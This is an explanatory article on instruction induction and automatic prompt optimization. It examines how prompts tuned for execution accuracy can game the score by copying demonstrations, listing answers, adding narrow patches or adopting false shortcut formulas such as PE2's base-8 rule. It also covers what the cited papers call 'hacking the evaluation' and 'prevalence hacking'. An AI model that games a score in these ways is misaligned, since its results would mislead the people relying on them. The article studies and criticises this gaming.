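# Copied Examples, Lookup Tables and Description Length in Instructions Scored by Execution

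## How instructions are induced from examples and scored by execution

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues the text a user gives it. That text, called a prompt, usually contains an instruction, such as "Translate this sentence." In instruction induction, a researcher instead shows the model a few input-output pairs, called demonstrations, and asks it to write an instruction that would produce each output from its input. Given cat → cats and river → rivers, the model might write "Give the plural of the word."

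To judge the resulting instruction, the researcher gives it to a language model, called the executor, without the demonstrations and measures how often the executor produces the right output. This score is called execution accuracy. Because no human has to read the instruction, execution accuracy has become the target of prompt optimizers, search procedures that propose, score and revise instructions automatically. But an instruction can score well without stating a rule. It may repeat the demonstrations or list the right answer for each known input, and a program that uses only the score cannot distinguish such an instruction from a rule.

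### The first benchmark

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2023) introduced both the task and the score in *Instruction Induction*, first released as a preprint in May 2022. They started from in-context learning, a model's ability to infer a task from demonstrations in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A model shown five casual sentences, each paired with a formal version, will often make a sixth sentence formal without being told the task. Honovich and colleagues wanted to know whether the model could also name the task. In their prompt, someone gives a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend writes an output for each. The prompt then lists the pairs and ends with "the instruction was", leaving the model to complete the sentence.

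The benchmark has 24 tasks with short, simple instructions. Some concern spelling (write the first letter, write the second letter) or grammar (form the plural, turn the sentence into the passive). Others ask for sums, translations of single words, or a rating of how similar two sentences are. For each task, the researchers divided the pairs into an "induce" set, from which the model writes instructions, and an "execute" set, which is held out for scoring and plays no part in writing or selecting the instructions. Each induction prompt contained five demonstrations drawn at random from the induce set. The researchers used 100 such prompts per task to obtain 100 instructions, and the executor followed each one on the inputs of the execute set. That set holds 100 inputs for most tasks but fewer for some. The task of naming what several things have in common had only 32 examples, half of them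 for scoring. In the task of naming the larger of two animals, the induce and execute sets have no animals in common.

Five demonstrations do not identify a rule with certainty. Honovich and colleagues give the example of a single pair with the input "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot", where the rule could be to write the words that contain a T or the words of three letters. Five pairs were still usually enough for people. On 23 of the 24 tasks, at least four out of five annotators wrote a correct instruction.

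In 2022, when this research began, the best model was the largest version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its instructions reached an average execution accuracy of 43.6 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent for instructions that people had written from the same kind of prompt and 6.5 per cent for those of the original GPT-3, a model of similar size without the fine-tuning. These figures do not measure current systems, but *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that small models such as Llama 3.1 8B still struggle to derive a usable instruction from examples.

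### What the score measures

Honovich and colleagues define a correct instruction as one that can guide a human to the expected output. They then put a model in the human's place. For an instruction I, an executor M and a set D of N input-output pairs (xₙ, yₙ), execution accuracy is

EA(I, M, D) = (1/N) · Σₙ s(M(I, xₙ), yₙ)

Here M(I, xₙ) is the executor's output when its prompt consists of the instruction and one input. The function s compares this output with the correct answer. In most tasks, s is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise; a few tasks accept any of several answers or give partial credit for shared words. Once the task has fixed s, the score depends on the instruction, the executor and the input set, so the same instruction can have a different accuracy with another executor or other inputs.

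The executor can affect an instruction's score more than one might expect. For the plural task, InstructGPT often wrote that one should add an "s" to each word. This is wrong for many nouns, but the executor tended to write the correct plural anyway, in one case turning "life" into "lives". For antonyms, most of the induced instructions were "Reverse the input", which could mean giving the opposite meaning, but the executor spelled the word backwards. For the passive task, GPT-3 frequently produced only the phrase "The friend wrote the following output:", which has nothing to do with grammar. This scored higher than InstructGPT's attempts at a rule because it apparently led the executor to rephrase the input in the passive.

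The human score of 66.4 needs the same caution. Since the annotators described nearly all the tasks correctly, much of the gap to 100 probably comes from an executor that could not carry out a correct instruction, or from answers that the matching rule rejected. Honovich and colleagues acknowledge that their metric assumes a good enough instruction-following model exists.

### From one guess to a search

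In the original experiment the model wrote one instruction per prompt and that was the end of it. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, turned the score into a target. They treat the instruction as a program in ordinary language and look for the one with the highest expected score over all the input-output pairs the task could produce. Their procedure, Automatic Prompt Engineer or APE, approximates this in a loop:

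1. Propose. A language model reads some demonstrations and writes many candidate instructions, 50 by default.
2. Execute. The executor follows each candidate on a random part of the training pairs, which gives each candidate a score.
3. Rank. The procedure keeps the best-scoring share and drops the rest.
4. Rewrite. A language model writes variations of the survivors that keep their meaning, and the loop returns to step 2.

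APE returns the candidate with the highest score on the training pairs. The rewriting step added little on these tasks, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of their default version. The gain came mostly from generating many candidates and choosing among them. On the 24 tasks, with InstructGPT as executor, APE's instructions averaged 0.810 on test inputs, compared with 0.749 for human-written ones. These averages cover the middle half of the tasks, which keeps extreme results from dominating.

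The loop is meant to maximize the expected score over every pair the task could produce, but it ranks instructions by their scores on the pairs at hand. An instruction that fits only those pairs therefore still ranks as a perfect answer.

Success on new inputs does not prove that the search has found the intended task. For the rhyming task, APE selected an instruction to write a function that returns the input with its first letter capitalized. This instruction scored 1.00 on the test inputs, whereas one that asked for a rhyme scored 0.55. The capitalized input passes because the check ignores capitals and accepts any word in the input's rhyming group, including the input itself. Zhou and colleagues describe such instructions as hacking the evaluation. They also found that instructions selected for InstructGPT lost much of their accuracy when GPT-3 followed them, and vice versa, so this kind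 of search fits an instruction to the particular model that executes it.

Later optimizers keep the same basic procedure but change its steps. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) describes the whole family as a search that evaluates candidate prompts and adapts them in response. The largest change is in rewriting, which now often starts from mistakes. In the version that *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) tested, the optimizer runs the current prompt on a training set, then gives a language model the prompt and the examples that came out wrong. The model writes revised variants, and the optimizer uses a separate validation set to choose which one to keep. After at most three rounds, it computes the final score on a test set. *GEPA* (2025) has the model reflect in words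 on its trials and errors, with the stated aim of learning high-level rules. However, a model that sees the failed cases while rewriting a prompt may copy them into it instead of generalizing from them.

These changes raise scores. In a comparison on the Instruction Induction tasks, *GFlowPO* (2026) reports an average of 51.9 for APE and 65.0 for its own optimizer. Neither number is directly comparable with the 43.6 from 2022, since a different executor alone could account for the difference.

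### A working prompt or a description

People induce instructions for two purposes and use the same score for both. One is to get a prompt that works. *Prompt-MII* (2025) defines instruction induction this way, as taking training data and generating an instruction that achieves good performance. By this standard the wording hardly matters. When *BayesPO* (2026) reproduced APE on the 24 tasks, the best prompt for turning numerals into words contained an instruction to write the number in words, then a question about what instruction had produced the pairs, then an unfinished sentence. It still reached an accuracy of 0.99.

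The other purpose is to learn something by reading the instruction. Honovich and colleagues proposed induction as a form of machine learning in which training would produce a sentence that best describes the data, instead of uninterpretable parameters. They hoped that people could inspect such a sentence and that it might be less prone to overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the training examples. If the outputs come from a model under study rather than an answer key, the induced instruction is a hypothesis about what that model has learned. In either case, a text that produces the right outputs without stating a rule doesn't serve this purpose, however high its score.

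### One task, three candidates

Suppose the five demonstrations for the benchmark's second-letter task are cat → a, house → o, bridge → r, lemon → e and spoon → p, and a prompt optimizer has three candidate instructions to rank.

- **Candidate A** states the rule: "Write the second letter of the input word." This takes about nine tokens, the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks in which a model reads text.
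- **Candidate B** repeats the pairs: "Answer as in these cases: cat → a, house → o, bridge → r, lemon → e, spoon → p."
- **Candidate C** is a table: "If the word is cat, answer a. If it is house, answer o. If it is bridge, answer r. If it is lemon, answer e. If it is spoon, answer p."

Instructions similar to Candidate B occur in practice. One of the optimized prompts that *FedPOB* (2025) lists for the Instruction Induction tasks contains a complete input-output pair, a question about finishing some tasks followed by its rewording.

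Suppose the optimizer scores the three candidates on the demonstrations themselves. Given the input "house", an executor with candidate A has to find the second letter, and writes "o". With candidate B, it finds "house" among the cases and copies the "o" that follows. With candidate C, it finds the sentence about "house" and follows it. The other four words work the same way. All three candidates therefore score EA = 5/5 = 100 per cent, so EA cannot rank them.

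The rule may even score lowest when the executor is weak. The best second-letter instruction that APE found, "input a word and output the second letter of the word", is a paraphrase of candidate A, and InstructGPT followed it correctly on 87 per cent of the test inputs. If its errors were independent, it would get all five demonstrations right with a probability of 0.87⁵, or about one half. Candidates B and C require no spelling on these words, only copying a letter already in the prompt. An optimizer using this score would therefore rank the copies above the rule about half the time.

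The candidates differ on words outside the list. For "planet", A gives the answer "l", C gives no answer, and B leaves the executor to infer the rule from the pairs by in-context learning. How well that works again depends on the executor. In the 2022 tests, InstructGPT gave the correct second letter in only 34 of 100 trials after five bare demonstrations.

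## Instructions that repeat the demonstrations

The five pairs in candidate B are copied demonstrations, meaning demonstrations reproduced inside an instruction. The executor can infer the task from them, so it does the induction instead of the model that wrote the instruction.

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, write a prompt with demonstrations as

P(x) = [I, e₁, …, eₖ, x]

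where I is the instruction, e₁ to eₖ are the demonstrations and x is the new input. Execution accuracy assumes that k is zero, so that the executor sees only I and x. But I is free text, and nothing in the definition prevents an optimizer from putting e₁ to e₅ inside it. The score then measures how well the executor learns from five examples. It would be the same if the model that wrote the instruction had no idea what the task was.

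A shorter version of candidate B would leave the rule ambiguous. Suppose it contained only cat → a, house → o and lemon → e. Both "write the second letter" and "write the first vowel" fit these pairs. For "planet", the first rule gives "l" and the second gives "a", and the instruction doesn't determine which the executor will write. The full candidate B rules out the first-vowel rule because it includes bridge → r and spoon → p, but a reader still has to work this out alone.

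### How examples get into an instruction

Many optimizers show real examples to the model that writes the instructions, even though the instructions are supposed to be general. *Promptbreeder* (2023) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model mutates the prompts. The model receives a mutation prompt M and the current task prompt P, and returns a new task prompt, P′ = LLM(M + P). In one kind of mutation, called Lamarckian, the model reconstructs an instruction from input-output pairs. Promptbreeder also has a few-shot version, in which each member of the population includes correct worked solutions alongside its instructions.

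In ProTeGi, the optimizer introduced in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), a model writes a critique of the executor's mistakes, then revises the prompt by summarizing and abstracting that critique.

Both systems show the writing model specific cases and ask it to do something harder than copy them. To summarize four mistakes, the model has to find what they have in common. Pasting them into the prompt is easier, and if this raises the score, the search keeps the resulting prompt and builds on it.

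Part of the rise can be spurious. In the experiments of Wan and colleagues, ProTeGi drew its critiques from the same validation questions on which it scored the candidates. A task with 250 questions, the usual size in their main benchmark, leaves 50 for validation. Copying four questions that the executor previously got wrong could therefore add up to eight percentage points because their answers are now in the prompt. The copies can raise accuracy on new questions only through what the executor infers from them.

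### Examples against instructions

Wan and colleagues, at Google Cloud AI Research, wanted to know whether it helps more to optimize instructions or examples, which researchers had mostly studied separately. Their main executor was Google's PaLM 2. They repeated parts of the study with Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash and checked some findings on GPT-3.5. All these models are now several generations old, so the figures are of historical interest.

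The main tests used 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that researchers considered difficult for language models, with subjects ranging from arithmetic to film recommendations. For each task, 20 per cent of the questions were used for validation and the rest for the final test. Every instruction optimizer started from "Let's think step by step" and could evaluate 32 prompts on the validation set. Besides APE and ProTeGi, the study included PromptAgent, which plans its revisions with a tree search, and OPRO, which prompts a model with earlier instructions and their scores to generate a better one.

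The examples came from the executor itself. Wan and colleagues took validation questions that it had answered correctly and reused its answers, including any reasoning, so nobody had to write model solutions. They put three of these into the prompt, either at random or after a search that also evaluated 32 combinations. The most successful search repeatedly swapped one example in the best set for another. Average test accuracies with PaLM 2, in per cent, were as follows:

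| Instruction | No examples | Three random examples | Three examples found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting phrase | 60.30 | 66.91 | 72.92 |
| OPRO | 63.04 | 68.50 | 73.06 |
| APE | 64.96 | 69.11 | 76.25 |
| PromptAgent | 65.66 | 67.65 | 72.77 |
| ProTeGi | 68.13 | 70.81 | 77.29 |

Optimizing the instruction helped, but less than optimizing the examples. The executor scored 60.30 with neither optimized, 68.13 with the best optimized instruction, and 72.92 with searched examples and the original starting phrase. Combining ProTeGi with searched examples scored highest but used twice as many evaluations. Wan and colleagues therefore also split a single budget of 32 evaluations between the two searches, and every split they tried beat spending the whole budget on one.

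The difference depended heavily on the executor. Optimized examples scored almost ten points higher than the best optimized instruction on Gemini 1.0 Pro (75.77 against 65.91) but only two points higher on Gemini 1.5 Flash (82.42 against 80.39).

In an experiment reported in the appendix, Wan and colleagues also had a model induce instructions from demonstrations, using APE's original prompt. These instructions averaged 56.7 per cent, less than the starting phrase, which contains no information about any task. Wan and colleagues concede that the induced instructions may describe the tasks better, but they scored lower because they tended to make the executor answer at once, without intermediate steps.

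Accuracy also fell less from validation questions to new test questions with optimized examples than with optimized instructions, in every combination of model and task set that Wan and colleagues compared. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, optimized instructions improved validation accuracy at least as much as optimized examples did, but the improvement did not carry over to the test. The difference may arise because a search over instructions can add any sentence that happens to suit the validation questions, whereas a search over examples can only choose among correct answers that the executor has already given. The study did not test this explanation.

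### Why the executor follows examples

An example can convey both a rule and a way of working. In the task "web of lies", each person in a chain claims that the previous one lies or tells the truth, and the model must say whether the last one is truthful. PaLM 2 got 55 per cent right with the starting phrase and 97 per cent with the best examples. Given those examples, it worked down the chain by copying their sentence pattern, in which a short conclusion about the speaker ("So Ryan lies") follows each claim.

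The best optimized instruction for the same task scored 82 per cent. Wan and colleagues argue that models respond better to examples even when an instruction states equivalent steps in words. This case is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the instruction's steps are not equivalent to those in the examples. It tells the executor to stop at the first person who lies, which is not a valid method. In a printed response, the executor ignored this, continued to the end of the chain and wrongly concluded that the last speaker was lying.

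Examples can also override an instruction. In a sarcasm-recognition task, the best examples gave the answer immediately, although the accompanying instruction was to work in stages. The executor imitated the examples and answered directly, which someone reading only the instruction would not have expected. Accuracy rose from 73 to 87 per cent.

### Examples inside the instructions

The examples discussed so far have been in their own part of the prompt, but Wan and colleagues also found examples inside the winning instructions. They call these passages quasi-exemplars and describe them as "surprisingly common in high-performing instructions", though they do not give a frequency.

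Their clearest case is hyperbaton, a task that involves choosing which of two phrases has its adjectives in the usual English order, such as "small archaic square leather sock" or "archaic small leather square sock". ProTeGi's best instruction starts with a numbered list of adjective types and a mnemonic, then reproduces four questions with their correct answers and explanations. The first of these still includes the executor's earlier wrong prediction, which suggests that the writing model pasted in a critique it was supposed to generalize from.

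Wan and colleagues separated the copied questions from the rest and tested both parts:

- The full instruction scored 84.5 per cent.
- The four copied questions alone scored 80.5 per cent.
- The instruction without them scored 71.0 per cent.

The starting phrase had scored 55.5 per cent on this task, so the stated rules alone added about 15 points. The copied questions alone added 25, which brought accuracy close to that of the full instruction. These accuracies are on test questions that the optimizer never saw, so the copies helped even where a lookup table would have been of little use.

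The instruction is a poor account of English adjectives. Its numbered list puts opinion before size, but its mnemonic puts size before opinion. The explanation of the sock question follows the mnemonic, and fits it only by treating "archaic" as an opinion. The explanations also complicate the comparison, because they leave fragments of a rule in the version with only the copied questions. That version's score of 80.5 per cent therefore reflects worked examples with commentary, and the questions and answers alone might have scored lower.

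The term quasi-exemplar also covers examples that the writing model apparently made up. One instruction for an arithmetic task consists entirely of a worked solution to the equation 2(x + 3) − 5 = 15. The task is to evaluate long bracketed expressions, never to solve for an unknown, so the equation almost certainly did not come from its data. The instruction scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 38.0 for the starting phrase. Another instruction scored 87.0 per cent on a task that involves making the name of a band or film funny by changing one character. It suggests changing "Metallica" to "Meatballs", which differs by far more than one character.

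Invented examples of this kind contain no inputs or outputs from the data, so they are not example leakage. They probably work by prompting a style of answer, such as writing out each step. But they have the same defect as descriptions, and the equation even points to the wrong task.

When the worked examples are enough to produce a high score, the search doesn't have to keep the instruction meaningful. Wan and colleagues quote an appendix to *Promptbreeder*, which reports that in the method's few-shot version the examples dominated and the task prompts often "drift into nonsense".

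### An audit from 2026

A newer optimizer puts an extra step between the examples and the prompt. Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGrad*, designed it for systems in which several language models, called agents, divide up a task. One agent might write search queries, for instance, while another summarizes the documents they retrieve. AgentGrad revises the agents' prompts as follows:

1. When the system fails on a training example, AgentGrad adds a hint to one agent's prompt at a time until the final answer is right. The hint contains the reference answer or the constraints that the answer must satisfy.
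2. The output that this agent produced with the hint becomes a pseudo-label, a substitute for a correct output that nobody has written.
3. A language model compares the pseudo-label with the agent's original output and writes a critique of the prompt, based on this one example.
4. Another call to the model groups similar critiques and writes one abstracted critique per group. It has orders not to depend on the examples' entities or exact values.
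5. The model rewrites the agent's prompt to follow the abstracted critique. AgentGrad keeps the new version only if it does better on the failures in the group and then on a validation set.

Because the hints can contain the answers, Chu and colleagues had a language model check the texts from three of these stages for reference-answer content. Pooled over five benchmarks, it found such content in 218 of 973 pseudo-labels (22.4 per cent), 112 of 973 single-example critiques (11.5 per cent) and none of the 312 abstracted critiques.

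Chu and colleagues still found some specific content in 3 of the 48 final prompts. They point out that in the last step the model receives examples as well as the abstracted critique, an arrangement they took from GEPA. The template for this step includes wrong and correct outputs and warns against rules that solve only those cases. An optimizer can therefore remove every answer from its critiques and still leak content through the examples it supplies in the last step.

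The zero is only as reliable as the judge, and Chu and colleagues do not report how often the judge agreed with human readers. The count of three also seems to depend on what counts as specific. Among the final prompts they print for GPT-5 mini, one for a question-answering system mentions the politician Dan Boren and the population of a parish called Ilha. Another removes the words "the Mighty Handful" from a name. A third suggests searching for the film "Little Children" and for an astrophysics centre at Swinburne University, and a fourth refers to a journalism department's WeChat account. These details all seem to come from particular questions. Several other printed prompts are identical to the ones AgentGrad started with, so they could not have picked up details from the examples. If the 48 include prompts like these, the rate among rewritten prompts is higher than 3 in 48.

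Still, the named details in these four prompts illustrate rules that the prompts also state in words. Unlike the copied demonstrations in the hyperbaton instruction, they do not form solved cases from which an executor could infer the whole task.

Abstracting the critiques into more general wording did not lower the scores either. Chu and colleagues tried a version that grouped the critiques but strung them together instead of abstracting them. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, the abstracted critiques led to a score of 73.89 per cent and the unabstracted ones to 72.67. On PUPA, which tests whether a system can help a user without exposing private information, the scores were 95.17 and 92.39. The HotpotQA difference is about the size of the statistical error.

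The same study's results are also a reason not to extend the 2024 ranking to newer models. With GPT-5 mini, the optimizer MIPROv2, which searches for instructions and demonstrations together, improved on the starting prompts by an average of 5.66 points, compared with 9.24 for GEPA and 11.76 for AgentGrad. These optimizers differ in much more than their use of examples, so the comparison does not isolate the value of demonstrations, but it makes it doubtful that examples generally matter more than instructions.

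### A useful method and a missing answer

Someone who wants a working prompt has little reason to object to copied examples. An optimizer already needs labelled questions to score its candidates, and Wan and colleagues point out that this scoring also yields the executor's correct answers without extra work. They object that copying inside instructions happens by accident, and they recommend searching for good examples openly, which gives the optimizer control over which ones it uses.

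*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) follows this approach in studying how prompt optimization affects model evaluation. It uses one procedure to optimize the instruction alone and another to optimize it together with examples, each with its own software. This separation also lets readers see where the instruction ends and the examples begin.

A copied demonstration does not answer the question of someone who wants a description. If they ask what instruction produced five pairs, a reply that repeats the pairs may be accurate and lead the executor to the right output every time, but they learn nothing new from it.

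It is reasonable to include examples in an instruction, since people also explain things by example and some tasks are difficult to explain in any other way. Few people could state what makes a misspelt band name funny, and three good cases might tell a reader more than a paragraph of advice. But examples are not a substitute for a rule, because the reader has to infer one from them and may arrive at a different rule from the executor's, as with the second letter and the first vowel.

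Deleting an example tests whether it only illustrates a stated rule or substitutes for it. Deleting the copied questions from the hyperbaton instruction lowered the score by 13.5 points. A weak executor can also cause such a loss, but here the remaining text gives two incompatible orders for adjectives of size and opinion, and the executor had been using the examples to choose between them or to ignore both.

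## Instructions that list answers or patch special cases

A lookup-table instruction assigns outputs to listed inputs but does not determine the output for any others. Candidate C is one, because it gives a separate order for each of the five words. The copied demonstrations in candidate B do not determine the output for other inputs either, but they are worded as a request for the executor to work it out.

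### When a list is a table

Two questions therefore separate the three candidates. These are the answers for "planet", which is not among the five words:

| Instruction | Does the text determine an output? | Does it ask the executor to infer one? |
|---|---|---|
| A, the rule | Yes, "l" | No |
| B, copied demonstrations | No | Yes |
| C, lookup table | No | No |

The same pairs are demonstrations if they follow "Answer as in these cases" and a table if they follow "Look up the word in this list". If the author adds "and answer 'none' if it is missing" to the second instruction, the rule becomes complete but false, because it gives the wrong output for "planet". If the pairs appear with no words around them, the executor has to decide whether to treat them as demonstrations or as a table.

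A capable executor may infer that each letter in candidate C is the second letter of its word and write "l" for "planet", although the text doesn't state this rule. Candidate C would then score well on new words, but only because the executor had inferred the rule. Different executors may also infer different rules. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports tests of two versions of GPT-3 on demonstrations that fitted more than one rule. When the inputs were pairs of texts, the original version tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, whereas a version tuned to follow instructions tended to rely on meaning. The wording of a list is therefore enough to classify it but not to predict its score, which also depends on the executor.

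### Exceptions and patches

Many instructions are part rule and part table. "Add s to the noun, but write 'children' for 'child' and 'mice' for 'mouse'" is a rule with exceptions. It gives a definite output for every noun, and it lists two words because adding s to them gives the wrong plural.

A special-case patch is a clause added to an instruction to correct one or a few known inputs. Suppose an executor given candidate A keeps answering "i" for "bridge". An optimizer could append "If the word is bridge, answer r." The rule already gives "r", so the clause corrects the executor's error without adding anything to the description of the task. It would raise the score on the five demonstrations by 20 percentage points and probably not affect the answers for other words.

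Patches are harder to recognize when they read like rules. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a search in which the model revising the prompt recalled individual failures. In one, the executor had confused a company with its CEO. The model added a rule to answer "who" questions with a person, not an organization, and checked that the executor now answered this question correctly. The rule mentions no specific input and applies to every "who" question, including those whose right answer is an organization, such as who publishes the Oxford English Dictionary. Rechecking the original question cannot expose such errors.

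Some optimizers now include a warning about this for the rewriting model. The prompt in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) states that patching the displayed items can look good in the current round and still fail on the next new case. It also bans a "disguised replay" of an item. For the second-letter task, that might be "If the word names a pet that purrs, answer a", which doesn't contain "cat" but helps with almost no other word.

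Patches can also accumulate, which *TextReg* (2026) calls "rule narrowing" when each added rule applies to only a few inputs. The guidelines for the optimizer in *SAGE* (2026) seem to encourage this. They tell it to write concrete "if X then Y" rules, trace every addition to specific errors, and keep all existing rules. On FiNER, a task of labelling figures in financial documents, its prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens as it added rules for telling similar labels apart, and the prompt did poorly on test data. Prompts from two other searches in the same study levelled off near 3,000 tokens. But working from individual errors doesn't always make patches accumulate. On AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps, the same optimizer produced the shortest prompts, at about 1,500 tokens, because its diagnosis of the errors led to a narrow fix.

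### A formula that fits the sample

An optimizer can also fit a formula to the examples it has seen. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (Ye, Axmed and colleagues, 2023) introduced PE2, which makes the model that writes the prompts examine each failed example and answer fixed questions, such as whether the prompt describes the task correctly. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, executed them. One task was addition in base 8, taken from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which includes a set of familiar tasks with altered rules. In one version, PE2 had to infer the rule from input-output pairs without being told the base.

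Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, and a column carries when its digits add up to eight or more, instead of ten or more as in ordinary addition. So in base 8, 5 + 6 = 13, meaning one eight and three ones.

PE2 started with an instruction to add the two numbers, which got none of the 20 validation pairs right. After three rounds it had a rule that got 35 per cent right. The rule was to add the two numbers, then add 2 if both were less than 50, or 22 if either was 50 or more.

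To see why this sometimes works, let S be the ordinary sum. When the ones column carries in base 8, it loses 8 and the next column gains 1, which counts as 10 to someone reading the digits as an ordinary number. The result is 2 more than S. When the second column carries, the result loses 80 and gains 100, a difference of 20. For numbers of up to two digits, the correct answer is therefore

S + 2c₁ + 20c₂

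where c₁ is 1 if the ones column carries and 0 if it does not, and c₂ is the same for the second column. The correction can be 0, 2, 20 or 22. PE2's rule allows only 2 and 22, and the choice depends on the size of the numbers instead of the carries:

| Sum | Ordinary result | Correct in base 8 | PE2's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 6 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| 75 + 7 | 82 | 104 | 104 |
| 76 + 76 | 152 | 174 | 174 |
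| 22 + 10 | 32 | 32 | 34 |
| 61 + 22 | 83 | 103 | 105 |
| 37 + 45 | 82 | 104 | 84 |

The rule fails on 22 + 10 because neither column carries, and on 61 + 22 because only the second does. In 37 + 45 both columns carry, but both numbers are below 50, so the rule adds too little.

PE2's rule is right for 1,232 of the 3,136 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 8, or 39 per cent. Ordinary addition is right for the 756 pairs, or 24 per cent, in which no column carries. Yet the instruction to add the numbers had scored zero, which suggests that the data contained no such pairs. That would explain why the rule always adds something. The test pairs came from the same source, so the rule's test score probably does not reflect errors like the one on 22 + 10.

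On test pairs, PE2's instructions for this task averaged 37 per cent over five runs. Instructions that explicitly asked for base-8 addition scored 17 per cent, or 28 after PE2 had optimized them. The executor was better at adding 2 or 22 than at adding in base 8, so selecting for accuracy would favour the false rule. If the executor could add reliably in base 8, the explicit instructions would score higher. Ye and colleagues call such instructions shortcuts and found a simpler one for base 9, which was to add the numbers and then add 11. This works only when both columns carry.

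Hints about the base did not reliably help. After one such hint, GPT-4 suggested that the numbers might be in base 80 and wrote an instruction to add them in that base and then add 1.

PE2's base-8 rule contains none of the pairs and gives an output for every sum, so it neither leaks examples nor works as a lookup table. But the threshold of 50 has no role in base-8 addition. It presumably happened to separate the examples that needed a correction of 2 from those that needed 22.

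### Accidents of the sample

Other instructions describe something the examples share by chance. *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two film reviews. One calls *Titanic* a well-made romantic film, and the other calls a cartoon a waste of time. If the reviews have different labels, the labels could stand for positive and negative, romance and cartoon, or formal and informal.

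Fan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write instructions for classifying reviews as positive or negative. They gave it four labelled reviews at a time, using the prompt from Honovich and colleagues. One bad instruction was "Read the review of comedy and determine if it is positive or negative", which restricts the task to one genre, presumably because of the films in the examples. Another was to give "an overall evaluation" of a text, with no mention of the two labels.

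The comedy instruction describes the task incorrectly, though it might not lower accuracy, since an executor that can judge reviews of comedies can probably judge reviews of thrillers too. The request for an overall evaluation is too vague to be false, but it doesn't specify the output format, so the executor could return a paragraph or a star rating, for example.

The proposed remedy is to show the model pairs of examples that differ only in what determines the label. An editor changes as few words of a review as possible to reverse its label, so that "I like this movie" becomes "I hate this movie". Genre and style are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain the difference in labels. Fan and colleagues generated 100 instructions from random reviews, 100 from reviews chosen for their similarity and 100 from edited pairs, then graded them by hand as correct, acceptable or invalid.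 The edited pairs led to clearly better instructions than the other two sets. Similar reviews did surprisingly badly, perhaps because they repeated too much irrelevant information.

Researchers' expectations can influence hand grading, but an experiment with automatic scoring gave similar results. The model received the examples directly and labelled new reviews. With 12 examples, edited pairs made almost no difference on film reviews from the same source (95.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.6 for random examples), but they raised accuracy from 85.4 to 90.8 per cent on Amazon product reviews and from 91.0 to 94.4 per cent on Yelp reviews. The gains were about two points on a more complex task, judging how one sentence relates to another.

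Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the editing is expensive manual work. A more basic difficulty is that an editor who can tell which words reverse the label already understands the task, so the method is better suited to communicating a known rule than to discovering one.

An instruction can also exploit an accident in how often an answer occurs. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes an optimized prompt for logic puzzles that says they always have definitive answers. The correct answer is occasionally "unknown", but the executor was usually wrong when it gave that answer, and it had given it for every example in the batch that led to the new wording. Discouraging the answer raises the score on the other puzzles, which the paper calls "prevalence hacking". An executor that obeys the prompt will get every puzzle wrong whose correct answer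 is "unknown".

### Tasks whose answer is a table

A partial table, PE2's formula and the puzzle prompt all fail as descriptions because they give a wrong output, or none, for some of the task's inputs. A list can avoid this fault, and some tasks need one to be described correctly.

For example, "Give the plural" is a good description for a reader who knows English and its irregular plurals. For anyone else, a correct description has to list them. If it lists only those in the sample, and "goose" was not among them, the reader will write "gooses".

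No rule derives Nairobi from Kenya. The instruction "Name the capital of the country" identifies the relation, and the executor recalls the capitals from memory. An instruction that lists five countries and their capitals without stating the relation is a lookup table, which gives no answer for a sixth country. A list of every country and its capital would always give the right answer, but a reader who knew no geography could not learn from it what the cities have in common. If the pairs are arbitrary, such as hotel guests and their room numbers, the complete list is the whole description.

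A task can also have very few inputs, such as one that maps each digit to the number of letters in its English name (0 gives 4, 1 gives 3, and so on up to 9, which gives 4). A table of all ten digits is not strictly a lookup-table instruction, because it gives the output for every possible input. For the same reason, nobody can test it on new inputs. The table works fully as a prompt, although it takes more bits to write down than the rule, and it is inadequate only for someone who wants to know why each digit gives the number it does.

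A human-written guideline often gives a rule and one illustration, such as "Convert the input word to its plural form, for example cat → cats." If "cat" comes from the data, this is example leakage and might earn a point on that input, but the instruction is not a failure, because the rule covers the same words without the illustration. An illustration can even correct a rule. In Ye and colleagues' list of the Instruction Induction tasks, the entry for the second-letter task reads "Extract the first letter of the input word", evidently by mistake, but the example beside it, cat → a, correctly gives the second letter.

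Special-case patches are the hardest to judge, because a clause with a specific name or number may be true of the whole task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that added real policy thresholds to its prompts. A ban on specific numbers would have removed them. The paper proposes asking whether a rule would still be correct if every evaluation case were replaced, and whether a fact about the domain makes it correct. A numerical limit that comes from the domain passes this test, but an identically worded limit fails if the optimizer inferred it from three failing cases.

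That last distinction is too strong for a description. Two rules with identical wording give the same outputs, so they are either both true or both false. Their origin still matters as evidence, since a written policy is a good reason to believe in a limit and three failures are not. A patch should count as a failure if it is false for other inputs in the task, regardless of its origin. By this test, the clause about "bridge" is harmless but adds nothing. The "who" clause is false, although an optimizer would discover this only from a question whose answer is an organization.

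## Measuring an instruction by its description length

The second-letter rule takes nine tokens no matter how many words it covers, whereas a table needs a new entry for every word. The minimum description length principle quantifies this difference. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down under a stated code, and the principle scores an explanation by its description length plus the bits needed to specify whatever it leaves open.

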